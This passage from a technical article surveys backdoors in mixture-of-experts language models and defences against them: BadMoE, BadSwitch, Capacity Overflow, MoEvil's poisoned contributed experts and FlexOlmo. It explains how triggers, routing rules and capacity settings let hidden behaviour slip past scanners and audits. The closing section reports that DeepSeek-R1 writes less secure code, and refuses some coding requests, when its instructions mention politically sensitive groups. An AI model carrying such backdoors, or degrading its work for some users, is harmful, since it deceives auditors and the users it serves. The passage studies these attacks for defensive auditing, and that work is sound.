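A user who can't detect the backdoor might still try to remove it. Wang and colleagues applied several general defences to the Mixtral model that had learned to insult users after a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced BadMoE's success rate from 100% to 98.5%, and a longer run of three passes through 4,000 examples reduced it only to 92.5%. After the longer run, the model never produced the insult on inputs without the trigger, so someone who tested it then would have seen no sign that a backdoor remained.

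BadMoE's advantage over ordinary poisoning was clearer against defences than in the original success rates. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rates of three ordinary methods to between 76% and 90%. CROW, a defence that trains a model to keep its internal activity consistent, reduced those three to 36% or less but left BadMoE at 81.5%. Pruning suspicious parts of the network left BadMoE at 85.5%, and storing the weights with fewer bits left it at 99%. Deleting words that make a sentence less fluent left it at 96%, probably because Wang and colleagues had favoured fluent triggers. BAIT, a general-purpose scanner, failed to flag the backdoored Mixtral and OLMoE models.

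Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because clean text for the task sends relatively few tokens to the altered experts, so fine-tuning changes them less. If so, a defender might do better by fine-tuning on clean text that does use those experts. But the comparison covers one training run on one task, and the methods used different triggers, so it doesn't establish that the choice of experts was responsible. The researchers tested clean fine-tuning only with LoRA, and did not test training all the weights, training on human preferences, or merging the model with others.

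### Pruning, rerouting and restoring experts

BadMoE relies on experts that the target task rarely uses, so a defender can try removing or blocking such experts without knowing which ones the attacker altered. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches. In one test, they pruned every expert whose usage on clean text fell below a threshold. In the other, they kept every expert but stopped the router from selecting the least-used ones, two of eight in each Mixtral layer and eight of 64 in each OLMoE layer. The router instead sent tokens meant for a blocked expert to the highest-scoring expert still available.

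The table shows the attack success rate on Alpaca and three measures of how much the defences harm normal performance: the quality of ordinary answers, scored from 1 to 10 by another model; the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries (ROUGE-1); and accuracy in classifying Amazon products.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate | Answer quality | Summary score | Product accuracy |
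|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no defence | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, pruning | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, no defence | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, pruning | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Pruning stopped the attack but ruined the models. It removed every expert used less than average (25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE). A lower threshold might have done less damage, but it might also have missed the altered experts.

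Rerouting did less damage, and Wang and colleagues think it could be useful for models with many experts per layer, where blocking a few affects a smaller share of routing decisions. But it still lowered OLMoE's summary score by 30%. Mixtral lost 18.5 points of accuracy on product classification, and nearly one in five attacks still worked.

Both defences also assume that the altered experts are among the least used on the defender's text. An attacker who knew about the defences could alter busier experts instead, which often worked just as well. Even an attacker who followed the original method might evade the defences by accident if the defender measured usage on a different kind of text, as with the experts that were idle on Alpaca but busy on SAMSum.

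Restoring clean experts is more precise and stopped the attack in every test, but it requires a trusted checkpoint. The defender doesn't need to know which of the changed experts are harmful, because they can restore all of them. Restoring them all also discards whatever those experts learned from the clean examples. It leaves the retrained attention in place, so it could fail against an attack that relied on attention alone. A defender who has a trusted checkpoint may do better to repeat the fine-tuning from it on data they have chosen. Wang and colleagues recommend that users check where a model came from, and whether anyone has altered the file, before they deploy it.

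## BadSwitch and Capacity Overflow: backdoors that depend on the serving software

Confirming that a model file is unaltered doesn't establish what the model will do, because its behavior also depends on the serving software. This software loads the weights, groups requests from different users into batches, and sends each token to its experts. Two research attacks depend on it. BadSwitch restricts which experts may run when an input contains the trigger. Capacity Overflow relies on a limit on how many tokens an expert accepts, so a model can pass a small test and then misbehave in a busy deployment.

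### How BadSwitch routes triggered inputs

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes the BadSwitch backdoor. The attacker first trains a model on poisoned text and finds the experts in each layer whose training differs most between text with the trigger and text without it. The attacker then trains the model again, restricting the router to those experts when an input contains the trigger and letting it choose from all the experts in the layer otherwise.

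In the earlier example, four experts had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, so experts 1 and 2 ran. If the attacker's set is experts 3 and 4, a triggered input with the same scores would run those two instead, with routing weights of 0.75 and 0.25. BadMoE's attacker, by contrast, had to find a trigger that the unmodified router would send to the altered experts.

The researchers tested Switch Transformer (an early MoE model from Google), Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on four tasks. In the two classification tasks, the trigger was meant to produce one fixed label. In the other two, which used web text (C4) and long answers to questions (ELI5), it was meant to produce an insult or a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates.

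| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AGNews) | Web text (C4) | Long answers (ELI5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 90.4% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 98.9% | 100.0% | 52.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.2% | 73.1% |

In further tests on Switch Transformer, the trigger made the model repeat the user's prompt 90% of the time and put errors into news summaries 60% of the time.

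Some of these backdoors would have been easy to notice. On news articles without the trigger, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 88.9% after training on clean data only. DeepSeek-MoE-16B scored 54.2% instead of 63.6%. The attack also put the trigger in half of the training examples, compared with 1% for BadMoE.

### Whether BadSwitch works under ordinary routing

When Wang and colleagues compared BadSwitch with BadMoE, they ran BadSwitch without any rule that responds to the trigger, so the router could choose from all the experts for every input. Across three models and six tasks, BadSwitch succeeded on 0.0% to 15.7% of triggered inputs. Two of these tests used the same model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and the same datasets as the original BadSwitch paper. The success rate was 9.3% for film reviews and 1.1% for news topics, while the original paper reported 100% for both. These low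 rates may largely reflect ordinary mistakes, since the same model misclassified about 4% of reviews without the trigger.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the router, which doesn't reliably select the trained experts unless forced to. If they are right, BadSwitch works as described only for an attacker who controls the routing code as well as the weights. Their finding wouldn't refute the original result, because they deliberately tested an attacker who controls only the weights.

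The BadSwitch paper is unclear about whether the attacker controls the serving software. It introduces the routing rule as a step in training, but also describes the rule as acting whenever an input contains the trigger. Its list of the attacker's abilities covers the training data and the fine-tuning but doesn't mention the serving software. In one of its two examples, a company that runs a review-writing assistant secretly slants reviews for paying clients. That company would control the routing. In the other, a developer hides a backdoor in its own model as a watermark and uses the trigger to recognise stolen copies. A thief would have no reason to install the developer's routing rule, so the watermark would have to work without it.

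One of the paper's experiments suggests that the attack may work without the rule. On Switch Transformer, the attack normally restricted triggered inputs to three of the eight experts in a layer. When all eight were allowed, which amounts to ordinary routing, the success rate on film reviews was 87.0%, slightly below the 90.4% with three.

These figures are noisy, though. With the standard settings, the success rate varied between 70% and 90% over ten passes through the training data, peaking at 90.4%. The paper also doesn't say whether it excluded reviews that were already positive, the attacker's chosen label. If it included them, a model with no backdoor would score around 50%, because about half the reviews are positive. Wang and colleagues did exclude them but didn't test Switch Transformer.

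Running the same trained models with the rule and then without it would settle the question. For now, the replication is good evidence that BadSwitch's weights have little effect on their own in the three models Wang and colleagues tried, but it is not evidence about a provider who also controls the software.

A provider with that much control hardly needs to alter the experts, because code that recognises a trigger to change the routing could just as easily replace the answer. Training the behaviour into the experts mainly helps to conceal it. The code then contains only a routing rule, which might pass for an optimisation, and the weights may behave normally when an inspector runs them in other software.

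### How an expert runs out of room

Capacity Overflow doesn't need code that recognises the trigger. It uses expert capacity, a limit that some software places on the number of tokens an expert can process in one batch. Routers rarely distribute tokens evenly, but hardware works most efficiently when the software knows the size of each expert's workload in advance. The limit is

$$C = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{E} \times c \right\rfloor$$

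where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $E$ is the number of experts, and the capacity factor $c$ sets how much room each expert has compared with an even share. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With 64 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.05, the formula gives 8.4, so each expert accepts eight tokens. If the router sends 12 tokens to one expert, four of them skip it. This version of the formula suits a router that selects one expert per token, and software that selects $k$ experts often multiplies the limit by $k$.

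A token that skips its expert continues through the model without that expert's contribution. Shared experts still contribute, and any other experts selected for the token may too. The skip can change the final answer, as *RankLane* (2026) notes for tokens dropped while a model is in use.

The limit applies to the whole batch, which may include requests from several users. Suppose the software fills each expert's eight places in order, and the last request in the batch has four tokens for a popular expert. All four tokens fit if earlier requests have taken four places, but none fit if they have taken all eight. The last user may therefore get different answers to the same prompt, depending on the other requests in the batch.

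In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) warned early on that an attacker could exploit this. They added a capacity limit to Mixtral, which has none by default. They then placed the question "1+1=" last in a batch of eight requests and controlled the other seven. When tokens from those seven filled one expert's places, a token from the question lost its place at that expert, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

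This was a small demonstration under favourable conditions. The two answers already had similar probabilities, about 26% and 20%, and the attacker controlled the order of the batch. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half the tokens in the batch. Batch dependence can also threaten privacy, since *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how to use it to recover another user's prompt.

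### A backdoor that appears under load

In the attack by Hayes and colleagues, the model is clean and another user causes the error. *Capacity Overflow* describes a model that its provider has trained to misbehave when experts reach capacity. The model classifies images, and its tokens represent image patches. The provider trains a backdoor into an early MoE layer, then trains the experts in a later layer to cancel its effect. As long as the later experts process all their tokens, the model usually classifies images correctly, even those containing the trigger. When too many tokens skip those experts, the cancellation fails and the backdoor takes effect.

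The researchers tested Google's V-MoE and Microsoft's Swin-MoE on photographs in 100 categories and on German traffic signs. The small batches had up to 32 images and the large ones had 128.

| Model and images | Attack success, small batches | Attack success, large batches |
|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, photographs | 8.9% | 87.0% |
| V-MoE, traffic signs | 8.4% | 81.6% |
| Swin-MoE, photographs | 3.1% | 83.6% |
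| Swin-MoE, traffic signs | 8.5% | 76.1% |

Both columns come from the same weights, so an inspector who had verified every weight would still not know which success rate applied to a particular deployment.

The attack works because the provider's configuration lowers the capacity factor for large batches. A larger batch alone doesn't activate the backdoor, because the capacity formula raises each expert's token limit as the batch grows. With eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.05, doubling the batch from 64 tokens to 128 raises the limit from 8 to 16. If the factor dropped to 0.5, for example, each expert could accept only 8 tokens from a batch of 128. The eight experts could then accept 64 tokens between them, so at least half the batch would go without an expert.

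The paper's measurements support this explanation. With the batch size fixed at 64 images, lowering the capacity factor raised the success rate from below 5% to above 60% for all four combinations of model and dataset. For V-MoE on photographs, the success rate was 87.0% at batch sizes of both 64 and 128, with the other settings unchanged.

The order in which the model drops tokens also affects the attack's success. V-MoE can save computation by lowering capacity and skipping the least important patches, but the attacker's configuration skips the most important ones first. With the standard order and the same tight capacity limit, the attack's success rate on photographs was 69.4% for V-MoE and 42.0% for Swin-MoE.

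The attack therefore depends on the victim adopting the provider's recommended settings. A user who kept the capacity factor at 1.05 would be largely protected. But many users might accept the recommendation, because lowering capacity to handle large batches more efficiently is a recognised practice.

Four standard backdoor detectors failed to identify the backdoor. The researchers ran them only on small batches with ample capacity, as they expected an auditor would, so the detectors might do better under load. One detector flagged both traffic-sign models but pointed to the wrong kind of sign. A cautious user might still have rejected those models.

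The paper gives only one clean accuracy for each model, 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points below that of a model without the backdoor. It doesn't say whether this figure holds in large batches. Skipping the most important patches could also make the model worse at classifying ordinary images, which could alert users to a problem.

### Which language models drop tokens

The researchers left language models to future work, partly because the software that runs them doesn't always expose the capacity settings. A language model that runs without a capacity limit can't be attacked this way. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their own attack failed on Mixtral in its default form. The language model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) was also trained without a limit. Its early training steps were about 15% slower than they would have been with a moderate limit, but the gap narrowed as the router learned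 to balance its experts. Megatron Core, a library for training large models, drops tokens only if the developer chooses that option, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. *MoEBlaze* (2026) notes that recent research has concentrated on routing without dropping tokens because it generally produces better models.

Token dropping is still used, however. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) compares dropping overflow tokens with sending them to other experts, in training runs for models with more than 250 billion parameters. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models in which experts select tokens, instead of the router selecting experts for each token. On average, 2.7% of tokens in one version and 8.0% in another had no routed expert in a given layer, though shared experts still processed them.

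Whether a service drops tokens also depends on its serving software, not just on how the developer trained the model. Knowing that a service runs Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4 therefore isn't enough to tell whether it drops them. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes serving software that drops about 10–20% of tokens to run models efficiently on Apple chips. The software reduces accuracy by only about 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal that tokens are missing their experts.

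Other requests can affect an answer even without a capacity limit. When a model generates text, fetching expert weights from memory can take longer than the calculations, and a batch of requests needs many different experts. According to *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 tokens can need 62% of a layer's experts, and a batch of 64 can need 95%. XShare, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) and *BASE* (2026) reduce the time spent fetching weights by considering the whole batch when choosing experts.

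In a simplified version of this approach, the software might load only experts 1 and 3 from the four-expert example. A token that would normally use experts 1 and 2 would then use 1 and 3. These methods are meant to increase speed, but an auditor who tests one request at a time may not see the routes that users' requests take.

### What an auditor should check

An auditor needs the deployed routing code and configuration as well as the weights. Hashes of these files would show whether any of them changed after the audit. The auditor should check the routing code for rules that examine the input's content before choosing experts and for lists of particular experts, because software that enforced BadSwitch's restriction would need some form of both.

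The capacity settings can also contain warning signs. Capacity Overflow uses a lower capacity limit for large batches, applies it to only one layer, and drops important tokens first. Lowering the limit for large batches has legitimate uses, but the other two choices are harder to justify, so an auditor should ask the provider to explain them.

Reading the code may not be enough, because a harmful rule can look like an optimisation. The auditor can also run the same inputs through the deployed software and through standard software with no capacity limit, then compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The number of tokens dropped at each expert is easier to interpret than differences in the results, because it should be zero when there is no limit.

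These tests should use the same batch sizes as the deployment. *Capacity Overflow* recommends testing a range of batch sizes and capacity settings, including some that make experts overflow. Hayes and colleagues suggest running especially sensitive requests twice, with the batch in a different order each time, and investigating if the answers differ significantly. The auditor should run any backdoor scanner under the same conditions, since a scan with ample capacity could miss a backdoor that appears only under load.

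Testing under load still doesn't reveal the trigger, so large batches of ordinary images might raise no suspicion. An operator with enough memory and computing power would do better to remove the capacity limit, so that every token reaches its selected experts and the experts that cancel the backdoor keep working. This would not stop a backdoor like BadMoE, which works under ordinary routing.

People who use a model through an online service usually can't make any of these checks, because they can't see the routing code or the other requests in their batch. They have to rely on the operator or an outside auditor. The auditor has to establish that the operator is running the same software they inspected.

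## MoEvil: a harmful expert contributed by an outsider

Some developers build MoE models from experts that other people trained, so an attacker may not need access to the finished model or the software that runs it. A particular person or group trained each of these experts, but the developer who assembles the model may know little more about them than a username. In the research attack MoEvil, a single harmful expert made an otherwise safe model answer most of the harmful requests it received.

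### How separately trained models become one MoE

Unlike ordinary upcycling, Branch-Train-MiX trains copies of the dense model separately before combining them. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on computer code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the three with the original model, using the four feed-forward networks in each layer as experts and averaging the attention matrices and other remaining weights. They added a new router and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens. Its average score across five kinds of task was 47.9, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 7B.

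Each source model supplies one network per layer. Researchers often call the whole set a single expert, so a "poisoned expert" in MoEvil is a set of networks, one in every layer.

Knowing who trained an expert, and on what data, isn't enough to predict what the expert will do in the combined model. The router hardly used the code expert without load balancing, but used it more than any other expert for both code and mathematics when load balancing was on. A contributor also influences the model outside the experts, since each source model supplies a quarter of the averaged attention weights.

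Meta trained all the copies itself, so it knew where they came from. *MOEVIL*, a 2025 security conference paper by Kim, Na and colleagues, considers developers who instead collect specialist models from sites such as Hugging Face. These developers have good reason to freeze the downloaded experts, because doing so saves a lot of computation and Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to performance when everything else was trained. But freezing also preserves anything harmful that a contributor trained into the experts.

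### Two obstacles for the attacker

MoEvil's attacker publishes a specialist model, for example in mathematics, and hopes that someone will choose it for an MoE. The attacker expects that person to use the model's feed-forward networks. The attacker doesn't know how the router will work and can't influence anything after the upload.

One obstacle for the attacker is that other experts dilute the harmful one. Suppose at the start of an answer, a harmful expert pushes the model with a strength of 10 towards complying, and a safe expert pushes it equally hard towards refusing. If the harmful expert has a routing weight of 0.4 and the safe expert 0.6, the combined push is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the model still leans towards refusing.

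The harmful expert also affects a token only if the router selects it. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the assembler trained the router on 1,000 examples from each specialist's field and 1,000 general instructions. This training was not meant to teach the router to send harmful requests to the mathematics expert.

These obstacles weakened two existing methods of harmful training. Each method produced a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to more than 96% of harmful requests when it ran alone. When each model was combined with three safe experts in a Llama-based MoE, the rate fell to 51.9% for one method and 0.8% for the other.

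MoEvil's training strengthens the expert's harmful output and makes the router more likely to select that expert at the start of an answer to a harmful request. For the first four tokens of such answers, the poisoned expert's average routing weight exceeded 0.33 in 11 of the 28 layers. Kim and colleagues write that a weight this high guarantees selection when the router picks two experts. That is true for a single token, but the average can exceed 0.33 even if the router didn't select the expert for some tokens.

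### What the attack achieved

Kim and colleagues made specialists in mathematics, coding, common-sense reasoning and medicine from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and another four from a Qwen model of similar size. They poisoned only the mathematics specialist in each group. The harmfulness score is based on answers to 520 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. It is the percentage of those answers that another model classifies as harmful, and it doesn't measure how dangerous each one is.

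The table also gives percentage scores on ordinary tasks and an overall capability score. A capability score of 100 would mean that, on average across fields, the MoE did as well as the clean specialist in each. "Harmful examples" refers to the more successful of the two existing methods.

| Mathematics expert in the MoE | Harmfulness | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning | Medicine | Overall capability |
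|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, clean | 0.58 | 76.0 | 58.5 | 78.2 | 55.9 | 95.7 |
| Llama, harmful examples | 51.92 | 77.0 | 56.1 | 79.3 | 55.9 | 95.3 |
| Llama, MoEvil | 79.42 | 76.7 | 59.8 | 79.3 | 55.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen, clean | 2.50 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 87.7 | 54.2 | 97.7 |
| Qwen, harmful examples | 35.19 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen, MoEvil | 64.04 | 79.7 | 63.4 | 87.5 | 54.3 | 95.2 |

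In the Llama-based model, the number of harmful answers rose from 3 to 413 out of 520, and ordinary performance improved slightly. The Qwen-based model lost 6.7 points on coding, equivalent to 11 of the benchmark's 164 problems. The existing methods also reduced its coding score, so the loss may have little to do with MoEvil. An assembler would find the loss hard to notice anyway, because they would have no clean version of the same model for comparison.

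The results varied widely with the design of the MoE. Across four kinds of router, harmfulness scores ranged from 32.9 to 79.4 for Llama and from 56.5 to 85.8 for Qwen. Adding two more safe experts to the Llama-based model reduced its score from 79.4 to 54.6. Kim and colleagues tested no more than six experts, so the effect of one harmful expert among dozens is unclear.

The choice of specialist mattered even more. Poisoning the coding specialist instead gave a score of 90.4, but poisoning the reasoning specialist gave 15.4 and the medical one 4.6. Kim and colleagues suggest that the last two scores were low because those specialists had learned to answer with a single letter, which is very unlike a long harmful answer.

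In MoEvil, the assembler also trained only the router, on 5,000 examples. Branch-Train-Mix normally trains the experts too, on billions of tokens. That extra training might weaken the attack, but MoEvil didn't test this.

### Why tests with harmful requests can reveal it

MoEvil makes the model less safe in general and, unlike a backdoor, needs no secret trigger, so anyone who asks for something harmful is likely to see the effect. If the model answers 79.4% of requests like those in AdvBench harmfully, the chance that ten independent requests would all get safe answers is about one in seven million.

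The assembler can find the problem even more easily by testing each specialist before combining them. The poisoned Llama mathematics model gave harmful answers to 502 of the 520 requests, and the clean one to none. The poisoned model scored only 0.7 points lower in mathematics, so an assembler who tested only mathematics would probably accept it.

A contributor whose model does badly on the safety test isn't necessarily malicious. Many people publish specialist models built on a base that never had safety training, and even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues argue that an assembler who rejected every unsafe specialist would lose useful abilities, and that repairing each one would be expensive. I think testing is still clearly worthwhile, because a few hundred requests cost very little and an assembler who finds an unsafe specialist can look for another.

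A more careful attacker could combine the two kinds of attack, so that the specialist refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. The specialist would then probably pass this test. Kim and colleagues didn't study that combination, so it isn't known whether the harmful behaviour would survive assembly as well as it does in MoEvil.

### Safety training for the router or for the experts

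An assembler who wants to keep an unsafe expert can apply safety training to the finished MoE. Kim and colleagues first tried this by training only the router. It worked well when one of the four experts was poisoned, but was largely ineffective when several were.

This may be because each additional poisoned expert leaves the router fewer safe pairs to choose from. The router selects two of four experts, which gives six possible pairs. With one poisoned expert, three of those pairs are entirely safe, so the router can learn to use them for harmful requests. With two poisoned experts, only one pair is safe. With three, no pair is safe, and the router can at best give the remaining safe expert most of the weight.

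Kim and colleagues also let safety training change the experts in four layers that were important to the attack. This greatly reduced harmfulness even with two or three poisoned experts, but it required training 3,512 times as many weights (about 1.2 billion instead of 344,000, calculated from the Llama model's dimensions). The researchers knew which layers to choose because they had designed the attack. A defender without that knowledge might have to train the experts in every layer.

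Training only the router also leaves the poisoned weights in the model. Fine-tuning can cause safety routing drift, so a user who fine-tuned the repaired MoE might bring the poisoned expert back into use.

Another defence uses MoEvil's own method to train one of the assembler's experts to attract harmful requests and refuse them. In the Llama-based model, this reduced MoEvil's harmfulness score from 79.4 to 29.8 and that of the "harmful examples" method from 51.9 to 0.6. A real assembler would probably do worse, because the defender in this test had the same harmful requests as the attacker and chose the expert that best suited the method.

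### FlexOlmo: experts that their owners can withdraw

It is hard to remove a contribution from a Branch-Train-Mix model, because the method averages the attention weights and then trains everything together. *MixtureKit* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building such models, notes that they are less flexible than designs that keep experts separate and intact. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025, is one such design.

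FlexOlmo's main purpose is to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a model without sharing their data. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo*, they can also deactivate their contribution at any time and receive credit when the model uses it.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a dense public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner receives a copy and builds a small MoE with two experts per layer, both taken from the public model. One expert and the attention stay frozen. The owner trains the other expert and its row of the router on private data. Because every owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen one, the new experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another.

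The assembler then puts all the experts and router rows into one model. During training, an owner's expert $i$ takes a token from the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $r_i$ and $r_{\text{pub}}$ are the two router rows, and $b_i$ is a negative number that makes the owner's expert claim fewer tokens. Without it, an expert that had competed only with the public one might claim too many tokens once it also had to compete with other owners' experts.

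A version with three owners' experts averaged 46.7 when trained this way, and 38.8 when the experts were trained without the shared frozen one. The full model has seven owners' experts plus the public one, and runs four of the eight for each token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This is a 24% improvement, although the paper's summary gives 41%. The researchers acted as the owners in these experiments, using datasets chosen to resemble private ones.

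The assembler can remove a contribution without retraining by deleting the owner's experts and the matching router rows. Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that owners can opt out "without any major damage at inference time". When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

News may be an easy case, however. The public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, and the full model scored 80.7, so there wasn't much to lose. On mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5, so removing the mathematics expert would probably lower the score far more.

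Removing an expert removes all of its influence only if nobody has trained the combined model. Shi and colleagues found that briefly training the router on public data after assembly raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. That training adjusts all the router rows while every expert is present, so the remaining rows may keep a slight influence from an expert that is removed later. If someone fine-tuned the whole model with a harmful expert in place, the other parts could learn from that expert's output, and deleting the expert wouldn't undo that.

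### Whether authorship and removal would limit the harm

No one appears to have published a test of a malicious contribution to FlexOlmo. Shi and colleagues did test whether an outsider could extract an owner's data from the model, and recovered 0.7% of a sample of mathematics documents. Unlike MoEvil, which is a risk to everyone else, data extraction is a risk to the contributor. Others have since adopted FlexOlmo's approach. Ai2 describes a Danish national project, FlexMoRE, that uses smaller experts, and *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies modular training to the later stages of a model's development.

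Contributions should be easier to check in FlexOlmo than in Branch-Train-Mix because of its design. An honest owner changes only their own expert and router row, so the assembler can compare everything else with the public model and reject the contribution if anything differs. The assembler can also pair each owner's expert with the public expert alone and send harmful requests to each pair. With seven owners, that takes seven tests, and a failure points to a particular owner. Removing one expert at a time from the full model would be less reliable, because if two owners had contributed harmful experts, either one might keep the model unsafe after the other was removed.

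FlexOlmo gives each contributor some control over routing, which MoEvil's attacker lacked. Each contributor supplies the router row that determines how often their expert runs. Doubling every number in the row doubles the expert's score before the bias is added, so a score of 0.6 would become 1.2 and could exceed another expert's 1.0. The assembler can look for this by comparing the rows' vector lengths and measuring expert usage on public text, and the optional router training might correct it.

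The privacy that attracts owners also prevents the assembler from inspecting their data. An honest hospital could unknowingly pass on a backdoor if someone had slipped a few hundred poisoned documents into its records. Even if the assembler knew exactly where the expert came from, it would have no reason to suspect it.

The nearest published experiments combine complete models. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five benign ones. When a router chose which model should answer each question, performance fell by 13.8% on average. When the models' predictions for each next token were averaged instead, performance did not fall overall, probably because each model contributed only a small share of the average. This fits the dilution that MoEvil had to overcome.

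Yang and colleagues then had an outside model score each member's answers and disabled the members with the lowest scores. This recovered about 95% of the original performance across the routing and discussion systems where they tried such defences. The method requires readable answers, but an expert inside an MoE produces only vectors, so an assembler would have to judge the specialist models, or FlexOlmo's pairs, before combining them. The method would also miss a contributor whose answers are good until a trigger appears.

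If the assembler of a FlexOlmo model identifies a harmful contribution, they can delete it and keep the rest of the model, whereas restoring the experts altered by BadMoE required a trusted checkpoint. Deleting the contribution doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded, so those people would each have to learn of the problem and remove the expert themselves.

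## DeepSeek-R1: conditional behaviour in a released model

In the attacks described so far, the researchers planted the harmful behaviour themselves, so they knew what triggered it and which parts of the model they had altered. Outsiders have no such knowledge about DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned certain politically sensitive places or groups. Another team linked some of R1's refusals to ten of its experts. Neither study shows that R1 has a backdoor in an expert.

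### R1's experts and training

R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the first three of its 61 layers are dense. The other 58 each have one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which the router selects eight for each token. R1 therefore has 14,848 routed experts, and each token passes through 464 of them.

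DeepSeek-AI's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes several stages of training. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It fine-tuned this model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. After another round of fine-tuning on a wider mix of data, it finished with more reinforcement learning. In the last 400 steps, part of the reward came from a separate safety model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines.

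DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. But outsiders don't have the full training text or a series of checkpoints like OLMoE's, so they can't trace a behaviour in R1 back to the data that produced it.

### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as web development and cryptography. They began each request by telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, and usually added a detail about the customer, such as that it was a financial institution or a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the task, so they should not have affected the security of the code. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this opening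 instruction, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no added detail in the instruction, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. This rose to 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The code was also significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

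In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 several times to build a complete web application for Uyghurs, using a prompt with many sensitive terms. R1 produced working sign-up pages and an administrator's panel, but every version had severe security flaws. In the version CrowdStrike describes in detail, the application didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe.

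R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help.

DeepSeek-AI's online service has a filter that could produce refusals like these. The filter looks for certain keywords in a conversation, then uses DeepSeek-V3 to check the answer against a list of rules, one of which requires compliance with local policies and laws. CrowdStrike avoided the filter by running the downloaded model directly, so the refusals must come from the weights.

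### How strong the evidence is

Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, it is 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, so the 8.2-point gap is a little over two standard errors. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 versions compared with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps on average.

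CrowdStrike describes several of its results as statistically significant but doesn't say which test it used or whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. Its broader claim about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong probably rests on more data, since CrowdStrike paired each with several kinds of customer. The combined figures would be much better evidence than the result for the Tibetan control system alone, but CrowdStrike doesn't give them.

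The scoring could also have introduced a bias. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 of the answers and found that the language model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time. The 9% error rate would do little harm if errors were equally common with and without the sensitive details, but it would matter if the model saw those details and scored the code more harshly because of them. CrowdStrike could rule this out by removing any mention of the customer from the answers before scoring them.

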